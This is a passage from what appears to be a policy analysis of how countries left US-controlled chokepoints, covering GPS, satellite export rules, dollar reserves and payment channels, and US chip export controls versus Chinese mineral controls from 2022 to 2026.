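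Users soon found a way round this by measuring the error with a receiver at a precisely known location and broadcasting a correction to receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard itself ran such a service for ships. The president announced in Clinton (2000), *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, that the degradation would end at midnight on May 1. A 1996 directive had given the government until 2006, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000). Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected rival explanations from the internet, none with much evidence, including that Washington wanted to undercut European plans for a competing system and that it wanted to help Al Gore's presidential campaign.

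The US decision in 2000 to stop degrading the public GPS signal did not stop Europe from building its own system. EU transport ministers approved Galileo, a system under civilian control, in March 2002, less than two years after the public signal improved, and its first services began in December 2016. The commercial prospects were part of the appeal, but the White House had also said, when it ended the degradation, that it could still block GPS in a particular region if it saw a need. In 2007 the US government decided to buy new satellites that lacked the ability to degrade the public signal, which made the 2000 decision permanent, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the official GPS website. Satellites that cannot degrade the signal worldwide are a much stronger assurance than a president's statement, but they do not prevent regional blocking, which was the more relevant threat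 to a government that might disagree with Washington in a war.

Chinese planners proposed a two-satellite navigation system in 1983 and the government approved it in 1994, according to Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2009). Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* quotes a retired senior officer who traced China's system, BeiDou, to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when the military lost track of missiles it had fired as a warning. A later account in the South China Morning Post reports only "suggestions" that the United States had disrupted the GPS signal on purpose. The missile episode can't explain why China wanted its own system, but it may well explain why China went on to build a much larger one.

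China set up an experimental satellite navigation system between 2000 and 2003 and planned regional coverage by 2012, according to eoPortal, a reference site on satellites. China's State Council dates the final launch to June 23, 2020, 26 years after the project was approved. Chinese drivers, ships and phones went on using GPS during those years.

China and the EU gained independence from the American system without having to give it up, because a phone can use several systems at once, and each new one makes its position more accurate. NDU Press (2022), the publisher of the US National Defense University, counts four global systems, owned by the United States, Russia, the EU and China, and regional ones owned by Japan and India. Several of these owners are American allies. Britain, which had helped to pay for Galileo, began planning its own system after it left the EU and lost access to Galileo's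 encrypted signal.

### Commercial satellites

In 1995 and 1996, two Chinese rockets failed while carrying satellites from the American companies Hughes and Loral. An insurance broker wanted to know why before covering another launch, and both companies allegedly helped the Chinese find out. The US government fined them heavily. Members of Congress feared that the advice had improved China's ballistic missiles, and they blamed a 1996 decision to move commercial satellites from the State Department's weapons rules to the Commerce Department's looser ones. Congress reversed that decision, and from March 1999 every commercial satellite was legally a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

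Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, points out that most of the violations concerned rockets, not satellites, and that the looser satellite licences had never allowed the companies to share such data. The new rule therefore tightened control over something that had not been the main problem. It also reached well beyond China. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), no other space power treated all commercial satellites as munitions or controlled the re-export of foreign satellites that contained its parts. A French company that put one American component in a satellite needed Washington's permission to send the satellite to a Chinese launch site. Allies had a similar experience with AI in June 2026, when they lost access to two American models under an order that covered all foreigners (Woodward and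 Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

European manufacturers responded quickly. The French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite equipment, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that it had bought a lot of American material before 1999 but had since cut its dependence because the licence delays were "unacceptable".

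The American share of the market fell sharply at first, but the size of the drop depends on the measure. Via Satellite (2000) used new contracts, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) used an industry association's figures, and Hoffner used manufacturing revenue, which companies record in the year of launch.

| Source | Measure | Before or around the change | After |
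|---|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | Contracts for large communications satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) |
| Los Angeles Times | Share of the world market | 75% | 45% (late 2000) |
| Hoffner | Manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05), then 69% (2013) |

Alcatel did not start selling its ITAR-free satellite until 2002, so the satellite could not have caused the earlier fall in contracts. Slow licences might have driven buyers away at once. The State Department blamed stronger competitors and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. A few months of orders is also a small sample, because the world buys only a few dozen of these satellites a year.

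Hoffner blames the later fall in revenue on the collapse of the telecoms boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. He also points out that a satellite takes at least three years to build, so the 69% American share in 2013 came from orders placed in 2010 or earlier, when the munitions rules were still fully in force. American companies won their customers back without any change in the law. Hoffner accepts that their share might have been higher under looser rules, but the rules did not push the United States out of the market.

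Estimates of the damage vary by source. A survey for the Air Force and the Commerce Department found that American space companies lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing, about 17% of their foreign sales and 1% of their total revenue. SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA* reports that an aerospace trade association, which was lobbying for reform, put the cost to satellite makers at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, about three times the survey's estimate per year.

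Hoffner reports that the manufacturer of the ITAR-free satellite had abandoned the line by 2013. A State Department investigation had found that the best-selling model had always contained American parts, because several US suppliers had neglected to get licences and the buyer had not known they were required. A company can therefore still depend on a supply chain it believes it has left, through a component several steps down.

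The Departments of Defense and State found a harm that market shares don't measure. When foreign companies stopped buying American parts, Washington learned less about what other countries were building in space, which weakened its panopticon effect. The departments concluded that treating ordinary satellites as munitions did little for security. But the 1998 law had taken the decision away from the president, which Congress had done for no other civilian item. Looser rules took effect in November 2014, with the ban on sales to China still in place. Because no president could loosen the control alone, none could trade it away in a negotiation, as the Trump administration did with the subsidiaries rule in 2025. For the same reason, the government took more than fifteen years to correct an overly broad rule.

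### How long exit took

| Hub | First purpose | Later use | Who left, and how | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cables (Britain) | Commercial messages | Cut off an enemy in war, 1914 | Germany, with state-backed wireless | 11 years to a few long-distance stations; no world network after 15 |
| Enriched uranium (US) | Civilian fuel in return for inspection and peaceful use | Stricter terms on existing contracts, 1978 | Western Europe, with Urenco and Eurodif | Over 15 years from the first joint proposal to the first plants; India changed supplier in about 4 |
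| GPS (US) | Military positioning, with a degraded civilian signal | Degradation ended in 2000; power to block a region kept | China, with BeiDou; the EU, with Galileo | China 26 years from approval to full service; the EU 14 to first services |
| Commercial satellites (US) | Keep missile know-how from China | Covered allies and ordinary parts, 1999 | European manufacturers, with other suppliers' parts | 3 years to a product, 6 to a launch; abandoned by 2013 |

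Countries could replace a supplier quickly when someone else already made the product. Europe had satellite manufacturers before 1999, and France was already enriching uranium when India needed a new supplier. Replacement took longer when a country had to develop a technology and pay for large plants or constellations before it got any benefit. These countries usually needed partners to provide money and orders, as Eurodif did, or a military reason strong enough to outweigh the cost, as China had. Germany's wireless network also needed neutral countries to allow stations on their soil, and Germany's enemies could compete for that consent. A country that wants to make its own AI chips faces a similarly slow process, because its factories need equipment that very few companies sell.

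In three of the four cases, the countries that left had begun seeking alternatives before the hub owner used its power against them. Germany founded Telefunken eleven years before Britain cut its cables, Europeans wanted their own enrichment plant two decades before the Act of 1978, and China proposed a navigation system thirteen years before the missile crisis. Clayton and colleagues would expect this, since governments in their model defend themselves in advance. Stuster would also expect it if rising powers simply want their own networks. Only the ITAR-free satellite clearly followed a restriction, and it was the one alternative that disappeared. A hub owner's heavy use of its power may therefore affect how much states are willing to spend on leaving more than whether they begin to leave.

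These four cases are a biased sample. Historians and policy analysts write about them because something dramatic happened, and the customers who stayed get little attention. In the late 1990s, for example, Asian utilities extended their contracts with USEC even though they could have bought from Europe. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what proportion of hubs are used as weapons or what proportion of users leave.

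One example of a control that kept to its purpose is enough to show that this is possible. The rule limiting the Treasury's use of SWIFT records to counterterrorism is a candidate. Selective Availability may be a better one, because it applied to every civilian in the world, including Americans, and the government ended it once it was doing more harm than good. The 1978 nuclear rules also come close. Every condition they added concerned ways a country could turn fuel or equipment into a weapon, although the rules also helped preserve American influence.

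This restraint did not stop other countries from building their own systems. The EU approved Galileo after the United States had stopped degrading GPS, and China kept expanding BeiDou after the 2007 decision. Both were responding mainly to what the United States could still do with the signal in a war.

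## Statistics on exit from the dollar and SWIFT

Exit from the dollar is harder to observe than the EU's launch of its own navigation satellites. A central bank that worries about American sanctions can sell dollars without announcing it, and a company can quietly ask its customers to pay in yuan. Economists therefore look for signs of exit in what central banks hold, how banks send payments and which currencies companies use in trade. If coercion drives users away, the shift should be largest among countries that are under sanctions or fear them, and it should have sped up after the US and its allies froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

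### The dollar's share of reserves

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the currency make-up of the world's foreign exchange reserves every quarter. *Whither International Reserves?* by Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell puts the dollar's share at more than 70% at the turn of the century and below 60% in recent years. Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?* reported a share of 56.70% at the end of June 2026, an average fall of about half a percentage point a year. Much of the fall came before Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012, so something other than the big financial sanctions must have started it.

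The IMF values all reserves in dollars, so exchange rates can change the dollar's share even when central banks buy and sell nothing. For example, if central banks hold $57 in dollars and $43 worth of other currencies, a 10% rise in the other currencies against the dollar turns the $43 into $47.30. The dollar's share then drops from 57% to just under 55%, a decline that would normally take four or five years.

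The dollar weakened sharply in the second quarter of 2025, and *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) corrected the IMF's figures for this. Strohecker and Ranasinghe reported that the dollar's share of reserves had fallen by only 0.12 percentage points after the correction. Over the whole of 2025, the share stayed at about 57% at constant exchange rates, according to the European Central Bank's annual review, *The international role of the euro* (2026).

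Central banks' euro holdings rose by nearly $100 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly through purchases, while their dollar holdings stayed at about $7.5 trillion. Central Banking's *Dollar's share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) attributes the dip in the dollar's share to the euro.

Over a longer period, the euro has gained less than smaller currencies. In *Trends in Global FX Reserve Management*, Brooks adjusted the shares back to 2017 and found a gradual move from the dollar into Australian and Canadian dollars, the yuan and other currencies. By 2025, central banks held about $1.7 trillion in what Arslanalp and colleagues call nontraditional reserve currencies, mainly those of Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. All four countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022.

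The US dollar, euro, yen, pound, and Australian and Canadian dollars together make up about 91.5% of the world's currency reserves, based on the shares reported in Realnoe Vremya's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до максимума с 2014 года*. The governments behind all six currencies joined the sanctions on Russia. A central bank that swaps US dollars for Australian ones spreads its risk but gains little protection from another joint freeze. The yuan would protect it better, but it makes up only 2.11% of reserves.

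### Gold and the fear of sanctions

A foreign government can't freeze gold in a domestic vault, so gold purchases may be a better sign that a country fears sanctions. *Gold as International Reserves* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2023) used annual data on 144 economies from 1980 to 2021 to estimate how the share of gold in a country's reserves differed when the United States, Britain, the EU or Japan had imposed financial sanctions on it. The estimates control for inflation, growth, trade, public finances and conditions in each year. They come from a Tobit model, which suits a share that can't go below zero or above 100%.

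Sanctions were associated with a gold share of reserves about 2 percentage points higher, compared with a sample average of 14.7%, and with gold holdings about 130 tonnes larger. The effect on the share persisted when Arslanalp and colleagues left out 14 emerging economies that had moved heavily into gold. They expected joint sanctions to have more effect than sanctions by one issuer, because a country in dispute only with Washington can move into euros. Joint sanctions did have the larger effect on gold's share of reserves, but sanctions by a single issuer had the larger effect on its weight.

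Half of the ten largest one-year jumps in gold's share since 2000 followed sanctions, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three of the five were in Belarus, and two of the five followed sanctions by Russia or by Paraguay's neighbours, none of which issues a major reserve currency. Timing can also mislead, because a government that expects a confrontation may buy gold before any sanctions. Russia began adding gold in 2007, seven years before the sanctions over Crimea.

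An economist at the US Federal Reserve, Weiss (2025), in *De-Dollarization?*, tested whether countries that buy gold are also leaving the dollar. He used confidential records of foreign governments' purchases of US assets from 2012 to 2023 and estimated

gold purchases = country effect + year effect + β × purchases of US assets + other factors

Over the whole period, the relationship between governments' purchases of gold and of US assets was generally indistinguishable from zero. It would have been negative if governments sold US assets when they bought gold. In 2022 and 2023 it turned positive, so governments that bought more gold also tended to buy more US assets. Of the 43 central banks that bought gold in those two years, only two had stayed out of the gold market in the previous five years. India added less gold in 2022 and 2023 than in the two years before the freeze.

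Weiss left Russia out of these estimates because sanctions barred it from dealing in US assets, and China because its early reports on gold were infrequent. These two countries and Türkiye made 64% of all gold purchases after 2008, and all three cut the dollar's share of their currency reserves while buying gold. His result is therefore good evidence that most gold buyers are not moving away from the dollar, but we can infer little from it about the US rivals with the most reason to do so.

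Weiss also suspects that the link between sanctions and gold depends on a few unusual observations, although he does not publish a test of this. He accepts that the freeze may have led some central banks to buy more gold and fewer US assets than they otherwise would have.

Rising prices also make the move into gold look larger than it is. The gold price rose by around 30% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. The ECB calculated the make-up of official reserves at the end of 2025 with and without those increases:

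| Share of official reserves, end of 2025 | At market prices | At the gold price of end-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 27% | 16% |
| US Treasury securities | 22% | 26% |
| Euro | 15% | 16% |

Central banks bought far more gold than before the invasion of Ukraine, over 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025. China has been the largest buyer since 2022, with over 350 tonnes, followed by Poland with 320. Poland is an American ally that borders Ukraine, so it probably fears a war more than a US freeze of its reserves.

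Surveys suggest that only a minority of central banks are concerned about sanctions. Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner (2026) cite a 2024 survey by the World Gold Council, an industry body, in which roughly a quarter of central banks said that sanctions or expected changes in the monetary order influenced their gold holdings. But the share of central banks that store gold at home rose from 35% in 2023 to 59% in 2025. This may be a clearer sign of concern than gold purchases, since a foreign government could freeze gold held in London or New York.

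### Russian, Chinese and European payment channels

Russia's central bank began building SPFS, its own version of SWIFT, in 2014. Like SWIFT, it does not move money, so its members still need accounts with each other or with a common partner. In March 2018 it had just over 400 members and worked only inside Russia. The number of foreign members grew from 23 at the end of 2020 to 52 in April 2022 and about 150 in January 2024, when SPFS had 550 members in total. At that point, an SPFS member could reach about a twentieth as many institutions as a SWIFT member.

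In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS. That November the US Treasury warned that it would aggressively target any foreign bank that joined from then on. These measures make demand for SPFS hard to judge, because a bank that wants to use it now has a strong reason to stay away or hide its membership. The Bank of Russia had already refused to name the members in 2022, and it does not publish enough data to show how much money the messages represent.

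China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) opened in 2015 and, unlike SPFS, settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. A bank in Dubai can pay a Chinese exporter's bank through a CIPS member without using a correspondent bank in New York. But many foreign banks still send their instructions to CIPS over SWIFT, so CIPS reduces reliance on American banks more than it reduces reliance on SWIFT.

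China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) processed about 175 trillion yuan, or roughly $24 trillion, in 2024, according to China's central bank. The ECB reports that CIPS activity rose by more than a third in the days around the outbreak of war in the Middle East in 2026. Some ships reportedly paid through CIPS, or in crypto-assets, to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

The yuan's share of international payments is nevertheless small. Prasad (2026) puts it at 3%, down from a peak of 4% in 2023, and puts the dollar's share at 59%, which has risen in the last couple of years. These figures exclude payments within the euro area. They come from SWIFT's records, which also omit payments that banks send entirely through CIPS or SPFS, so they are bound to understate exit from SWIFT.

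France, Germany and Britain founded INSTEX in January 2019 so that European companies could keep trading with Iran after SWIFT had suspended Iranian banks. It matched debts so that no bank had to make a payment between Europe and Iran. If a German company sold €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and a French company bought €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian exporter, the French company would pay the German one, and a partner organization in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the exporter.

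INSTEX completed one confirmed transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in March 2023. It matched European sales to Iran against Iranian sales to Europe, so it needed trade in both directions. If Europeans bought only €200,000 of Iranian pistachios, INSTEX could settle only €200,000 of medicine sales to Iran. Iran's main export was oil, and European refiners had stopped buying it for fear of American penalties, which left few Iranian sales to match.

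INSTEX also began with food, medicine and medical equipment, which US sanctions already largely exempted. The European governments blamed Iran for blocking further deals, while Iran complained that INSTEX did not cover oil. Even if they had agreed, a new payment channel could not have protected companies from secondary sanctions.

### Trade with Russia and its neighbours

Russia has changed the currencies it uses in trade much faster than central banks have changed their reserves. Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin said the dollar and the euro made up 15% of Russia's international settlements by the end of 2025, according to Realnoe Vremya. Russia's government wants to appear independent of both currencies, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

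Using Russian customs records, economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) independently found an earlier shift in the same direction. The yuan's share of Russian import invoices rose from about 3% in 2021 to about 20% by the end of 2022. Use of the yuan also grew in Russia's trade with third countries, especially those whose central banks had currency-swap agreements with China's, which suggests that existing access to Chinese credit made it easier to switch.

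In the euro area, which was under no such pressure, the mix of currencies used to pay for imports barely changed. The euro's share rose from 52.8% in 2024 to 53.1% in 2025, according to the ECB. *De-dollarisation*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts the dollar's share of the EU's external imports at more than half. Both shares can exceed half because the ECB also counts the euro area's imports from EU members outside it, such as Poland and Sweden.

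Some of Russia's apparent exit from Western trade is rerouting. EBRD economists found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan grew more for sanctioned goods than for other goods after the invasion. This suggests that traders sent some of the sanctioned goods on to Russia, although the increase was much smaller than the direct trade Russia had lost. When a machine goes from Germany to Russia through Kyrgyzstan, the statistics overstate Russia's separation from the West, and the German company still gets paid, often in euros.

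### How much the averages hide

There is good evidence that the dollar remains dominant. It is on one side of almost 90% of currency trades, and foreigners held a record $9.2 trillion of US Treasury securities at the end of 2025, according to ECFR. European investors drove much of the growth in these holdings. But private investors have less to fear from an asset freeze than governments do. In March 2026 official institutions, mostly central banks, had $2.7 trillion of Treasuries in custody at the New York Federal Reserve, the lowest amount since 2012. The ECB links the latest drop to the war in the Middle East, during which some central banks sold assets to support their currencies, so the low total does not necessarily reflect fear of sanctions.

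World averages can also hide a complete exit by a medium-sized country. If a country with 2% of the world's reserves held 60% of them in dollars and moved all those dollars into other currencies, the dollar's global share would fall by 1.2 points, about half the effect of the 10% exchange-rate movement in the earlier example.

Both readings are therefore partly right, since most countries have stayed with the dollar while Russia has largely left it. Russia's exit shows how quickly a large economy can leave the dollar after its main banks lose access and a powerful neighbour offers another currency. It is weaker evidence that countries leave because they have seen another country punished.

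China is a better test of that, and the evidence is mixed. According to Chinese figures that Weiss cites, the dollar's share of China's reserves fell from 79% in 1995 to 58% in 2015, well before the freeze of Russia's reserves. But according to a recent market analysis cited by the ECB, China has kept accumulating dollars.

A small average change is still a poor guide to how much power Washington has kept. Clayton and colleagues estimate that even a small rival can remove a lot of leverage if its services are a good substitute. Russia can now pay for much of its trade in yuan, so further Western financial sanctions would hurt it less than the first ones did, even if no other country left the dollar.

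The allies have frozen a major economy's reserves only once in recent decades, in 2022, and the effect is hard to isolate because the freeze coincided with a war, high inflation and rising interest rates. Central banks also change their investment plans slowly. The ECB cites a survey in which over two-thirds of the central banks that took account of geopolitical risk had not changed the currencies they invested in. A response to the freeze may still come. In the World Gold Council's 2026 survey, 74% of the 76 central banks expected the dollar's share to be lower in five years, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026).

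Some exit from the dollar probably goes unrecorded as well. Countries report the currencies in their reserves voluntarily and in confidence, and the IMF now estimates what they don't disclose. After 2021, the World Gold Council's estimates of official gold purchases were more than twice the amount in the IMF's data. According to Weiss, analysts suspect that China, Russia and Saudi Arabia made most of the unreported purchases. China and Russia are also the countries most likely to want protection from American sanctions.

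## The record of US chip controls and Chinese mineral controls, 2022 to 2026

Chip and mineral controls are better documented than a central bank's choice of currency. A government has to publish a rule before companies can obey it, and it normally gives its purpose in the rule, so anyone can compare that purpose with what the government did next.

The stated purpose still deserves some suspicion. American export control law rests mainly on national security and foreign policy, so BIS has to give a security reason for a rule even when officials have other motives. Speeches, licensing figures and the timing of decisions help show what else they wanted.

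### From military chips to a lead over China

On October 7, 2022, the United States issued a rule that cut China off from the most powerful AI chips. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips and the use of chips in supercomputers, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It applied to chips based on their processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe the rule's aim as slowing China's military modernization.

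Jake Sullivan had described a broader aim three weeks earlier, in a speech in Washington on September 16. He said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that in advanced chips it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The two aims call for different rules. A trustworthy promise about who will use the chips reduces the danger that the Chinese military will design weapons with them. But no promise from a Chinese buyer can be enough to maintain a US lead in AI, because a hospital or search company that trains better models also narrows the gap.

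Later rules moved towards the second aim. In October 2023, BIS changed the performance limits, which brought more chips under control. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended BIS's authority over foreign-made equipment, and the same package restricted high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS also added 140 organizations to its list of restricted companies, and gives weapons and other military uses as the reason.

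An industry able to make advanced chips can also supply the military, so BIS could argue that its aim had not changed. But the same reasoning would justify holding back almost any advanced industry in China.

### Whether AI safety researchers shaped the controls

Some critics hold AI safety researchers partly responsible for the US chip controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to compute governance, an idea that spread among people working on AI safety, and to the "choke point" thinking popular with security officials. According to the essay, an early interest in preventing anyone from misusing AI turned into an interest in China around 2021 and 2022. In the essay's account, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, was a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and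 former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department then drove the Biden administration's export control policy.

In Gupta and Reddie's account, the chip controls arose mainly from national security concerns, and officials did not need a theory about AI safety to adopt them. They point to Ben Buchanan, who labelled data, algorithms and compute the "AI Triad". He argued that compute gave the United States a lasting advantage because advanced chips come from few places and officials can block shipments. The approach also suited agencies that already wrote export rules as numerical limits. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that Washington had also restricted early semiconductors during the Cold War.

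The accounts overlap, because Buchanan wrote about the triad while he was at CSET and later worked in the Biden White House. Grants and job changes are evidence of contact between safety researchers and officials, but not of whether that contact changed the rules. The content of the rules is better evidence. A safety control would apply to a reckless developer anywhere, while the 2022 rule denied chips to China and placed no requirements on American laboratories. Safety researchers may have helped officials see chips as the thing to control, but officials targeted China because it was a rival.

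If the critics are right, the drift began before there was a rule, as an argument about preventing misuse by anyone moved into government and narrowed to one country.

### The worldwide rule that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Trusted allies had easy access to advanced chips, most other countries had quotas, and countries such as China were denied almost all access.

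In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Gupta and Reddie observe that the Commerce Department cited the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy, but did not address the dangers the rule was supposed to reduce. They call this "objective drift". Because Washington had never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, officials could drop a limit without having to argue that the harm had become less likely.

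Dropping the rule that rationed chips to friendly countries was not drift in itself, since the rule may have been a poor way to keep chips out of China and the damage to diplomacy was a fair objection. The Commerce Department's failure to issue its promised replacement for 18 months is harder to defend. In that time, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

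Holland & Knight note that when BIS formally removed the old rule in November 2026, it also removed the rule's control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That control was the part of the chip regime closest to a safety measure, although the government had already restricted two American models through a separate order.

### Selling chips for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, with performance low enough to pass the earlier limits. It was good at inference (running a finished model). In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell it there, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

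The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said that Washington would license the H20 after all, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the negotiations over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, when the chip was still as useful in a supercomputer as it had been in April, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

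In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. He announced on social media that the government's share would be 25% this time, ArcaMax reported. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced the presumption that such licences would be refused with case-by-case review. BIS defends the rule by pointing to the security requirements applicants must meet to qualify for review.

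The House Foreign Affairs Committee later published the licensing figures. According to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), companies asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese-linked customers, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%, by May 11, 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The committee stressed that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with ties to the Chinese military. That share is accurate for the list as it stood in November, but Tencent was the only large buyer on the list when BIS signed its licence, and its chips were about 17% of those approved. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) explains that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February,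 soon withdrew them and did not list them again until June.

Few of these chips reached China. In May 2026 about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had started but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia's Chinese sales rose to $2.4 billion between August and October, which was 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. Nvidia (2026) reported that data-centre revenue rose 21% from the previous quarter to $107.6 billion, so its Chinese sales were under $0.9 billion in the earlier quarter and less than $3.3 billion over the two. If each chip cost $25,000, Nvidia sold at most about 130,000 of them, or 15% of the number that BIS had approved for both companies.

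American caution only partly explains the low numbers. China did not allow the purchases until the middle of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that were trying to build up their own chip supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence of how far the administration would have gone if customers had been more eager to buy.

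On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop shipping H200-generation chips to China, as Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported. Nvidia stopped even though it still had licences.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of AI chips to adversaries (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for two years. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post complaining that the bill would limit Trump's ability to use chip controls to position the United States against China. Congress had accepted the same loss of flexibility in 1998, when it took control of commercial satellite exports away from the president. Sacks's objection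 is an unusually open statement that the White House valued chip controls partly for their flexibility.

### China's controls and the Busan truce

On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington released new chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials used in cutting tools. It also tightened reviews of graphite sales and prohibited exports to American military users of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but the ban applied to only one country, and its timing left little doubt that it was retaliation.

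Rare earths followed the same pattern. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. It widened the controls that October, less than two weeks after BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the October measures also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. They applied to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths as well, much as American rules apply to foreign-made chips.

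Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. The White House published the terms, which Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) sets out:

| China agreed to | The United States agreed to |
|---|---|
| Pause the October rare-earth controls for a year | Suspend the extension of its restrictions to Chinese subsidiaries |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Halve a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl, from 20% to 10% |
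| End its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm | Drop a threatened tariff of 100% |
| Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans that season and at least 25 million a year for the next three years | Extend the pause on some of its other tariffs for a year |

Washington's concession on the subsidiaries was part of an explicit exchange for Chinese minerals. The agreement also covered tariffs and soybeans, so no single item can be valued separately. The White House terms did not relax the limits on advanced chips themselves. Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks later, and the only public price was the 25% share of revenue.

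China has since extended its side of the truce for short periods. On November 9, 2026, it prolonged the pause on the newer rare-earth controls to January 10, 2027. Two weeks later it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to January 27. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to US military users remained in force. China thus bargained with the part of the 2024 measure that hurt ordinary American manufacturers and kept the part it could best justify on security grounds.

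The truce looked less secure by the end of November 2026. Washington announced plans for new tariffs on countries it accuses of excess manufacturing capacity, with a 20% rate for China, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond. Xi was due to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies had been renting chips overseas that they could not buy. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not clearly say whether that covered renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced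 compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 750 of them would need more than four years at full speed to carry out the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example of a training limit.

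The threshold is therefore far too low to single out the training of leading models. A low limit makes it harder for a customer to split a large job among several providers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the agency also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, citing dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. But a limit of 750 chips will also catch a good deal of ordinary business.

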